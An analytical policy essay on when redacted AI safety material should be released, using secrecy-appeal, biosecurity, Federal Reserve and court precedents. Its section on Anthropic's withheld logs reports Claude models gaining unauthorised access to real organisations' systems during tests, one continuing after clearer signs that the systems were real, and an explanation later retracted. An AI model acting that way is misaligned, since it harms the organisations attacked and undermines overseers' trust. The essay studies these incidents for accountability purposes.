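| Period | Documents reviewed | Released in full | Released in part | Kept as they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2015 | Over 2,400 | 694 | Over 1,100 | About 600 |
| 2024 | 33 | 20 | 6 | 7 |

In both periods the panel released something from at least three-quarters of the documents. People presumably appeal when they expect to win, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of all government secrets are unjustified. Still, three-quarters is far more than the FBI's 6.4%. The panel's members work for the same government, but most of them had no part in the decision under appeal.

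The panel is also slow. In 2024 it decided 14 appeals, closed 44 others without a decision and received 34 new ones, leaving about 1,200 pending. At that rate, it would need about 50 years to clear the queue. One appeal it decided that year, apparently from 2014, concerned documents about American involvement in Laos in 1961. An agency had withheld them in full, and the panel released them all.

Appeals also depend on a few persistent people. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that a core group of researchers and historians filed most of the panel's cases. If an AI developer reconsidered redactions only when someone asked, it would probably never reconsider most of them.

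Government employees can use the panel too. In 2024 someone at the National Security Agency with access to a secret argued that the agency had classified it wrongly. The panel sided with the agency but told it to mark the sensitive portions more precisely. Anthropic gives its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, who could bring similar challenges if the company had a panel to hear them.

### The advisory board that reversed itself on bird flu

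In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. The board recommended publishing the findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Scientists and health officials who needed the details would get them privately.

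In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. According to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), they concluded that redaction was "not viable" for the H5N1 papers because the private channel would be hard to set up quickly under so many national and international laws. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) mentions American and Dutch export rules as one obstacle. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that the experts favoured full publication at a later date.

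The NSABB met again in late March to consider revised papers and new data. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority concluded that the mutations in the papers didn't appear to produce a virus both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They thought the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation on flu. The minority thought Fouchier's virus did appear to have both properties, so his paper could help someone cause harm in the near term. They also doubted that surveillance programmes could use the data soon. The health secretary accepted the board's advice in April, and both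 papers were in print by the end of June.

One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, complained in a letter leaked to *Nature* that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to Maher in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. He objected that the meeting favoured flu researchers with an interest in the result and included nobody who worked on the front lines of surveillance. He also called the classified security briefing useless. The National Institutes of Health denied steering the board, according to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012).

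Whether or not officials steered the vote, they had effectively removed redaction as an option because they considered private sharing too difficult. Members had to choose between full publication and none, even if they still preferred redaction. The board did have a good reason to reconsider, since the authors had supplied new evidence about the danger.

The problem was likely to recur. Osterholm wrote that Fouchier had already found another mutation, which could raise the same issues in his next paper. The board advised leaving out any additional information that would help someone build a more dangerous virus, and urged the government to create a secure way to share such findings. An AI developer should arrange private access before it has to decide on a release, as the DNA screening researchers did with IBBIS. It could also follow the NSABB in publishing the minority's reasons, which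 in this case showed that the two sides disagreed about the facts as well as the acceptable level of risk.

### Four possible deciders

The developer knows its own redactions best. It knows when it has replaced a filter, it can act within days, and it doesn't have to send a dangerous file to anyone else. But it has the most to lose from publishing Item C, and the FBI's record suggests that an organisation that reviews its own secrets will usually keep them.

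A regulator could order publication against the developer's wishes. Its staff could also hold security clearances and know things about likely attackers that the developer doesn't. But the EPA's experience suggests that a regulator would face lawsuits and might fall behind. It might also be too cautious, since people would blame it for a release that went wrong but rarely notice an unnecessary redaction.

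An outside reviewer would be more independent than the developer and probably faster than a regulator. Anthropic already asks its external reviewers whether its redactions are reasonable, though they can't overrule the company. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve their selection. But Anthropic acknowledges that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for this work. A reviewer with few other clients might hesitate to overrule the company that hired it. A panel of three reviewers who serve fixed terms and decide by majority vote would be harder to pressure.

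The company's board or a supervising trust could weigh commercial secrets against the public interest, and staff would have to follow the board's decision. Anthropic's policy already gives its board and the Trust a similar task. Both must approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, which is also the argument for eventually releasing Item B. This creates a conflict of interest over Item C, though, because they might have to decide whether to publish the reasons for a deployment they had approved.

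None of the four is the best choice for all three items. A sensible rule would require a second party's approval for whichever decision would do more harm if it were wrong. For Item C, unnecessary secrecy is the worse mistake, so the developer should be free to publish the memo early but need approval to publish it late. For Item B, publication is the worse mistake, so the developer should need approval to release anything. The developer should need approval to publish Item A either early or late, because releasing the report too early would help attackers and withholding it for too long could hide a weak filter.

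### Renewing redactions in each risk report

Each of Anthropic's regular risk reports must describe noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the last report, so it is a convenient place to revisit old redactions. If Anthropic reported replacing a filter, it could check every redaction that was waiting for that change. A table at the back could list each open redaction with its original date and its status (released, renewed or not yet due).

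Reviewing old redactions should be manageable if the review dates are staggered. Suppose a developer publishes four reports a year, makes 20 new redactions in each and never releases any. After three years, it would have 240 old redactions to review with its next report. If it reviewed redactions only on their anniversaries, it would have 60. If it also released half of the redactions it reviewed each time, it would have 35, which a small team could probably examine in a few days.

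However, a report every few months is too infrequent for Item A. If the item became due the day after one report, it might wait six months for the next. The developer should release each item when it is due and use the risk report to catch any it has missed.

Renewal could also become a formality, as the FBI's reviews seem to have been. To make this less likely, the developer should have to write a new reason for each renewal, whereas chemical companies can reuse a ten-year-old one. It should also publish the share of redactions it renews and send any redaction it has renewed twice to an outside reviewer.

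Anthropic's policy also provides for a third party to check, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures. That check could confirm that every redaction due for a decision that year got one. The reviewer wouldn't need expertise in biology or filters, because it wouldn't have to judge whether the decisions were right.

The table could help attackers, who might guess that the old evasion methods still worked if the developer renewed the delay on Item A. The developer could reduce this risk by using the same wording, such as "release test not yet passed", whether the filter had failed the test or the testers hadn't finished.

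### A sample release label

The label below is an illustration, not a format any developer uses. It assumes the fictional developer launches its assistant on January 15, 2027, and withholds all three items that day.

| | Item A: filter test report | Item B: biology questions and answers | Item C: approval memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Would help users evade the current filter | Could help someone cause biological harm | Commercial secrets and staff privacy |
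| Trigger | Outside testers confirm that every route to a model passes the release test | Novices can already get the same help from free sources that nobody can withdraw | None, only the date |
| Backstop date | April 15, 2027 | January 15, 2028, then every year | January 15, 2030 |
| Decider | Outside reviewer approves release or a delay | Developer can renew, but government specialists must approve any release | Developer can release early, but an outside panel must approve any delay |
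| If nobody decides in time | Developer publishes the general findings and marks the item overdue | Item stays secret, and the specialists take over the decision to renew | Escrow holder publishes the memo without staff names |

Under the last row, the developer gains nothing by ignoring a deadline. For Item B, the penalty is losing control of the decision rather than automatic publication, which would endanger other people.

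The outside panel could delay Item C only for a specific passage, such as a trade secret that still had value, and would have to publish its reason.

The decision-maker for item B would be the hardest to find. The specialists would need to understand both biology and what novices can learn from AI models, and a government would have to give them the authority to decide. Until then, IBBIS might be the closest substitute, since it already reviews requests for access to the hazardous protein designs.

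## Whether late publication still holds decision-makers to account

If nobody acts sooner, the escrow holder on the sample label will publish Item C, the approval memo, in January 2030, three years after the launch it approved. Readers might learn from it that the executives had overruled a serious warning. But by then the executives might have left, the model might be out of service, and the state might have missed its deadline for seeking a penalty.

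Retrospective accountability is the ability to examine a past decision, demand reasons for it and impose consequences for it. Even a very late release lets people examine the decision, but may come too late for them to get reasons or impose consequences.

### Temporary secrets and unknown ones

Thompson (1999) argues in *Democratic Secrecy* that citizens can't judge a policy they don't know about, but some policies would fail if everyone knew about them. One way to resolve this dilemma is to keep the policy secret temporarily and let citizens judge it afterwards. Another is to publish the general policy and hide only the details. For example, a police force could announce that it uses unmarked cars without saying where they are.

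Judging a policy afterwards can't undo any harm it has done, and officials who choose the release date can wait until nobody cares. Thompson therefore also wants the secrecy itself to be open to debate. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* gives his phrase for this, "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The public can then know the rules for keeping a secret, and object to them, without knowing the secret itself.

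Anthropic's published list of grounds for redaction is this sort of publicity. It lets outsiders debate why Anthropic withholds a passage, but without release dates they can't tell when they will be able to judge it.

In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) classifies secrets by whether outsiders know they exist, an idea he takes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance, what the boss said is a shallow secret. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, it is a deep secret, and she cannot ask about it. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) makes the same point about freedom of information requests, which are much more likely to succeed if the requester knows roughly what to ask for.

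Pozen treats the depth of a government secret as a matter of degree. A secret is deeper if fewer people know it exists, if they are all the same sort of people, if they know little about it, or if they find out late. A marked redaction is therefore a shallow secret, and giving it a title and a release date makes it shallower. The test results that Anthropic left out of its sabotage report without marking a redaction were a much deeper secret.

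The depth of a secret also depends on who knows it. A few outside reviewers may do more to reduce it than the Anthropic employees who see the company's full risk reports, because outsiders have different loyalties and can object without risking their jobs.

Marking a redaction doesn't always give readers enough idea of what is being withheld. Pozen discusses the radiation experiments that the US government carried out on people during the Second World War. Americans knew that the military had secrets, but few could have guessed that this was one of them. Similarly, a label such as "redacted for public safety" could cover a routine filter test or something that would shock readers, so it should also name the subject of the withheld material.

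Neither theory covers mistakes that the developer hasn't noticed. Anthropic's February risk rating, which it later corrected, was wrong because of a filter gap that nobody at the company knew about.

Pozen's point about timing matters most for delayed release. He argues that a hypothetical CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader would still count as a deep secret if the public learned of it immediately afterwards, because nobody outside could have influenced the decision. He accepts that delay is sometimes the best option in practice, but he measures a secret's depth by whether people find out while they can still affect the policy.

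Outsiders have more time to influence an AI deployment than an assassination, because the developer decides every day after launch to keep the model running. A memo published two months after launch can still affect those decisions.

The expectation of later scrutiny may also help whoever keeps the secret. *Democracy, Transparency, and Secrecy in Crisis* cites a 2014 study by Michael Colaresi, which found that states with retrospective oversight had more support for military action and more success in crises. Citizens may be more willing to trust a secret decision if they expect to inspect it later. But the study compares countries, which differ in many other ways.

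### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on whether the prospect of late publication changes behaviour comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. From the 1970s, its staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes.

In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts had survived in the archives. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. Members expected the same rule to apply to new transcripts, and the Fed formally adopted it in February 1995. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

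Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they began to expect that the public would read it. The votes alone would show little of their disagreement. *The FOMC*, an earlier paper by the economist Ellen Meade, found that members formally dissented in 7.5% of votes but disagreed about interest rates in roughly 30% of the discussions.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used records of these spoken disagreements and found that publication made members who cared about their careers less willing to contradict the chair. In a 2004 version of the paper, the effect appeared in opinions on both current interest rates and the likely direction of future policy.

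Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for benefits as well as costs. They used software to analyse the transcripts, concentrating on the four years on either side of the change and the 19 people who were members when it happened. They also separated each meeting's discussion of the economy, which members prepare for weeks in advance, from its discussion of interest rates, where members have to react to the chair's proposal.

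Comparing averages before and after 1993 isn't enough, because the economy was changing too. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have more to gain or lose from their reputation, so publication should affect them more, while a recession would affect the whole room. The last column of the table shows how much more the measure changed for a newcomer than for a colleague with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system:

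| Part of the meeting | What the researchers counted | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | Numbers mentioned | +53% | +48% |
| Interest rates | Numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |
| Interest rates | Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Interest rates | Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Interest rates | Words | +30% | No clear difference |

Members arrived with more data and read out longer statements, but asked each other fewer questions. Relative to veterans, newcomers covered a wider range of topics than before in the prepared discussion. In the discussion of interest rates, they kept to a narrower range and were less likely to disagree with Greenspan.

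After 1993 the staff began to edit the transcripts lightly and may have removed short interjections, which could explain some of the average decline in statements. The editing is less likely to explain the difference between newcomers and veterans, unless the staff edited newcomers' remarks more heavily.

The two teams agree that publication discouraged dissent, but they disagree about how much that matters. Meade and Stasavage set out to measure the loss of dissent. Hansen and colleagues found that newcomers also gained influence over which topics their colleagues, especially Greenspan, discussed. They concluded that the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from reduced dissent. But they didn't measure whether interest rate decisions improved, and influence over topics doesn't show that they did.

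For AI developers, the most useful finding is that future publication affected people at Federal Reserve meetings immediately, despite a five-year delay, but only because they knew about it. The Federal Reserve also published transcripts from before 1993, but members at those meetings had spoken freely because they thought the tapes were gone. A developer that promises a release date on launch day may get a better-prepared memo. If it doesn't decide to publish until years later, that decision can't have influenced whoever wrote the memo.

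The delay didn't protect frank discussion very well either. Newcomers became more cautious even though nobody outside would read their words for five years. A three-year delay for Item C is therefore unlikely to make junior staff speak freely if the memo names them.

People can also have the real argument off the record. Greenspan used to visit other governors individually before meetings, and no transcript covers those conversations. To check whether such talks could explain their results, Hansen and colleagues looked only at the presidents of the regional banks, who worked in other cities, and found stronger effects. The executives of an AI company usually work much more closely together, so they could more easily agree on a launch before anyone wrote the memo.

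### An accident report that came out too late

On October 6, 1948, an engine caught fire on an Air Force B-29 that was testing secret electronic equipment, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Six crew members and three civilian engineers died. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the accident report.

The Air Force refused to release the report, saying it would reveal military secrets. The judge offered to read it privately, but the government refused that too. He therefore treated the Air Force's negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000.

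In 1953 the Supreme Court overturned that judgment in *United States v. Reynolds*. The justices had not seen the report, but they found a reasonable danger that it mentioned the secret equipment. They also noted that the widows could question the three surviving crew members instead. The widows settled for $170,000, and the case became the foundation of the state secrets privilege, which the government still uses to keep evidence out of court.

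Early in 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned online that the government had declassified its accident files, and ordered the papers. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Government Lied in Landmark Secrecy Case* (2003), the papers attributed the crash to poor maintenance and training. The families' complaint, quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, said the papers held no secrets and consisted of "admissions of negligence".

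The government disagreed. The Department of Justice's brief, *Herring v. United States*, notes that the papers called the mission an electronics project, gave the altitude it required and described repairs for the engine problems. Both accounts could be largely right, since a report can contain a few sensitive details and still be mostly an embarrassing story about maintenance. If the Air Force had redacted those details in 1950 and released the rest, the widows could have used it in their lawsuit.

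The families asked for the difference between the original award and the settlement, plus half a century of interest, which came to more than $1 million. They lost for several reasons:

- **The ordinary deadline had passed.** A party normally has one year after a judgment to ask a court to reopen it because of fraud.
- **The remaining route was very narrow.** The families had to show that an officer of the court had intentionally deceived the court itself. Aldisert (2005), in *Herring v. United States*, called the presumption against reopening such a case "a steep cliff-face to scale".
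- **The Air Force's statement had a truthful reading.** It had warned against disclosing "its mission or information concerning its operation". The families took "its" to mean the secret equipment, which the report barely described. The appeal court thought it more naturally meant the plane, and found that the widows' own lawyers had read it that way in the 1950s.

Aldisert also wrote in a footnote that it is nearly impossible to know what would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier. If the court had needed to decide whether the details of the mission were sensitive, he wrote, it would therefore have given the government some benefit of the doubt.

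Fisher argues in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege* that the government misled the courts in *Reynolds*. Even if he is right, the families could do little about it by the time they had the original report. Two of the three widows had died, as had the Air Force secretary who claimed the privilege, and the precedent had been in use for half a century. Proof of authenticity, such as a hash commitment, would have added nothing, because the families already had the original.

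If the developer recorded its reason for each redaction on the day it made the redaction, later readers would know what danger it had in mind, which would avoid at least the problem in Aldisert's footnote.

### Anthropic's withheld logs

In 2026 Anthropic released within weeks disputed evidence about the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

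| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks real systems during a test, and nobody notices |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three later incidents but doesn't publish the logs |
| August 10 | Members of Congress ask for the logs |
| August 24 | Anthropic replies without them |
| September 2 | A follow-up letter sets a new deadline of September 15 |
| September | Anthropic discloses the January incident, changes its explanation and publishes one transcript |

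On July 30 Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. On this account, the models mistook what they found there for a simulation, and they repeatedly described it as one in their written reasoning.

The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) sent Anthropic the August letter, signed by 22 members of Congress. The members requested the logs and asked how Anthropic knew what the models had believed. They pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that a model's written reasoning often omits what drives its behaviour, and asked whether the company had checked in any other way.

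Anthropic's reply mentioned follow-up experiments but gave few results. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. Anthropic had said that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test this claim without the logs. He also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been only three incidents.

It couldn't. Anthropic had found the fourth in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. Its original search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

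Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation. It now thought the models had been biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation, and that some had been reckless. In the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed".

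For five to nine weeks, outsiders couldn't check an explanation that turned out to be wrong. Anthropic says its early analysis suffered because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That is a good reason to publish a tentative conclusion, but it doesn't explain why outside researchers couldn't have the transcript in August. The delay may have given Anthropic time to remove details about the victims, though it could have published an edited version earlier.

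Despite the delay, the members of Congress could ask the right question because Anthropic had told the public that the incidents had happened and what its explanation relied on. In Pozen's terms, the logs were a shallow secret, meaning that outsiders knew they existed but not what they contained. Nobody could ask specifically about the January incident because even Anthropic didn't know about it.

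The delay also didn't prevent changes to Anthropic's models and tests. By September the company had added tests for this kind of behaviour and tried a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident on two newer models. Those models took harmful actions less often, but still at a worrying rate. Anthropic was already running experiments and arranging METR's investigation when the second letter arrived, so the letters may not have caused the correction.

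The letters also could not compel Anthropic to do anything, because individual members of Congress can ask for documents but need a committee to issue a subpoena. Anthropic published one transcript, although the four incidents involved seven test runs. METR got much wider access, including to employees, for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic also promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what to report and when.

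### Four questions for a late release

These cases suggest four questions to ask before relying on late publication:

1. **Is the record complete?** In *Reynolds* the families eventually got the whole accident report. Anthropic's July disclosure was missing an incident.
2. **Can anyone still impose a consequence?** It could be a legal penalty, a dismissal or damage to someone's reputation. At the Federal Reserve, concern for reputation seems to have been enough.
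3. **Are the people who decided still within reach?** Someone has to be able to ask them for their reasons.
4. **Can the deployment still change?** The developer might withdraw the model, add a safeguard or at least treat the next model differently.

The other three depend on a complete record. If a developer has deleted the staff's doubts from Item C, publishing it promptly could clear executives who deserve blame.

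The other questions can have different answers. A company might have retired a model but still employ everyone who approved it. The company could then be fined, and the same people could make a better decision about the next launch.

### California's one-year deadline

The answer to the second question depends partly on legal deadlines. California's SB 53 lets the state's Attorney General seek civil penalties from large developers. The grounds include failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement and failing to follow their own safety framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was in progress, according to another analysis.

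That second analysis also describes an exemption for false or misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This makes Item C more valuable as evidence, because the approval memo may be the only document that shows whether the executives believed what the developer told the public in its safety report.

The state probably has only a short time to sue using that evidence. California's *Code of Civil Procedure section 340* gives the state one year to sue for a penalty under a statute, unless another law sets a different period. SB 53's penalties appear to fall under this rule. A court might count the year from a later date than the violation, for example if the developer was still breaking its own framework.

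If the one-year rule applies and runs from launch day, it would expire well before SB 53's five-year retention period. The fictional developer would face these dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 15, 2027 | The developer launches the assistant and publishes a misleading safety report |
| January 15, 2028 | The state loses its chance to seek a penalty for the report |
| January 15, 2030 | Item C comes out under the sample label |
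| January 15, 2032 | The developer may delete the redacted text |

For the last four of the five years, the developer would keep evidence that the state could no longer use to seek a penalty for that report. In the first year, the Attorney General could demand the full text during an investigation, but would need some reason to open one, and that reason might be in the redacted text.

Retaining documents still has some value after the first year. Private lawsuits can have longer deadlines. For example, a victim of fraud in California generally has three years from discovering the fraud to sue. An old document might also show that a mistake a developer made within the past year repeated an earlier one.

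The simplest fix would be for the California Legislature to count the time limit for seeking a penalty from the date the developer releases the redacted text, with a final limit at the end of the retention period. It lengthened a similar deadline in *CA AB287*, which gave the state three years instead of one to seek a penalty under its cannabis laws. Until SB 53 has a longer deadline, a developer could sign an agreement with the Attorney General not to count the time during which it withholds a passage. Few companies would volunteer for this, but it would be a convincing sign that a redaction wasn't meant to delay release until the deadline had passed.

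### The test at 90 days, one year, five years and 25 years

The answers below assume that the developer follows SB 53 but makes no extra promises:

| Delay after launch | Complete record? | Consequence? | Deciders within reach? | Deployment can change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Probably, for whatever the developer wrote down | Yes, including a state penalty | Yes | Yes |
| One year | Probably | Yes, but the state's deadline is about to pass | Mostly | Perhaps, and its successor can |
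| Five years | Yes, but the duty to keep redacted text is ending | Mainly to reputations | Some have left | Probably not |
| 25 years | Only if someone chose to keep it | Almost none | Few | No |

The entries in the last column worsen quickly because developers replace their models often. The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6. By the time Anthropic reported it in September, the company was already testing Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

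The table doesn't show that some problems take longer than 90 days to appear, so readers of material published at that point may not know which passage matters until something goes wrong. Anthropic needed about seven months to find the January incident. The developer's duty to correct the record should therefore continue after an early release.

When material is published five years late, it influences decision-makers mainly because they anticipate its release. The Federal Reserve's members had no reason to expect a fine, but they cared what colleagues and future employers would think. An AI executive might care as much, but one who expects to be rich and retired in five years has less to fear than a young economist with a career ahead.

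After 25 years, publication is useful mostly to historians. They may find a pattern across many companies, which is worthwhile, but a developer would mislead people by calling this accountability.

Item A, the report on evading the filter, is likely to come out in time to hold decision-makers to account, because the developer expects to publish it after about 90 days. If the report shows that the original safety case exaggerated the filter's strength, the Attorney General would still have about nine months to act.

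Late publication works badly for Item B, the biology questions and answers, because some of it may never be published. Instead, a government specialist with clearance has to check the questions while the model is in service and publish an opinion on whether they tested the real threat. This is close to Thompson's second way out of the dilemma, because the public can judge the general procedure without seeing the questions.

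### Whether Item C needs any delay

The case for delaying the approval memo rests on commercial secrets, staff privacy and frank advice.

Commercial secrets justify removing particular passages. The competitor's launch date could stay secret for a few months without holding back the reasons for approval. Privacy justifies leaving out the objectors' names but not their doubts. The executives who signed the memo should expect to be named publicly, because it records their decision.

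The argument that publication discourages frank advice is more serious. In the B-29 case the Air Force also argued that witnesses would admit less to accident investigators if their statements became public. The Supreme Court accepted a privilege for such confidential statements in 1984. Engineers may similarly stop writing down their private worries if they expect them to be published.

The Federal Reserve studies suggest treating prepared documents differently from meeting notes. Publication harmed spontaneous argument most, while newcomers brought more data and a wider range of topics to the prepared discussion. Since an approval memo is a prepared document, the developer could publish it and keep the notes of the meetings behind it confidential, though outside reviewers should be able to read both.

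Executives might respond by writing a bland memo. To make that harder, the developer should require in advance that every memo include the evidence the executives relied on, the strongest objections, and their reason for going ahead despite each one. A reviewer who had read the meeting notes could then say whether the memo left out an important objection.

Most of Item C therefore needs no delay, and the three-year date on the sample label is too late. The fictional developer should publish the memo with the safety case on January 15, 2027, leaving out the names of the staff who objected and the few commercially sensitive passages. It should release those passages by October 15, 2027, which would leave the Attorney General three months to act on them. If a passage is still commercially sensitive then, the developer should send it to the Attorney General in confidence and publish it once it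 loses its commercial value, by January 2030 at the latest.
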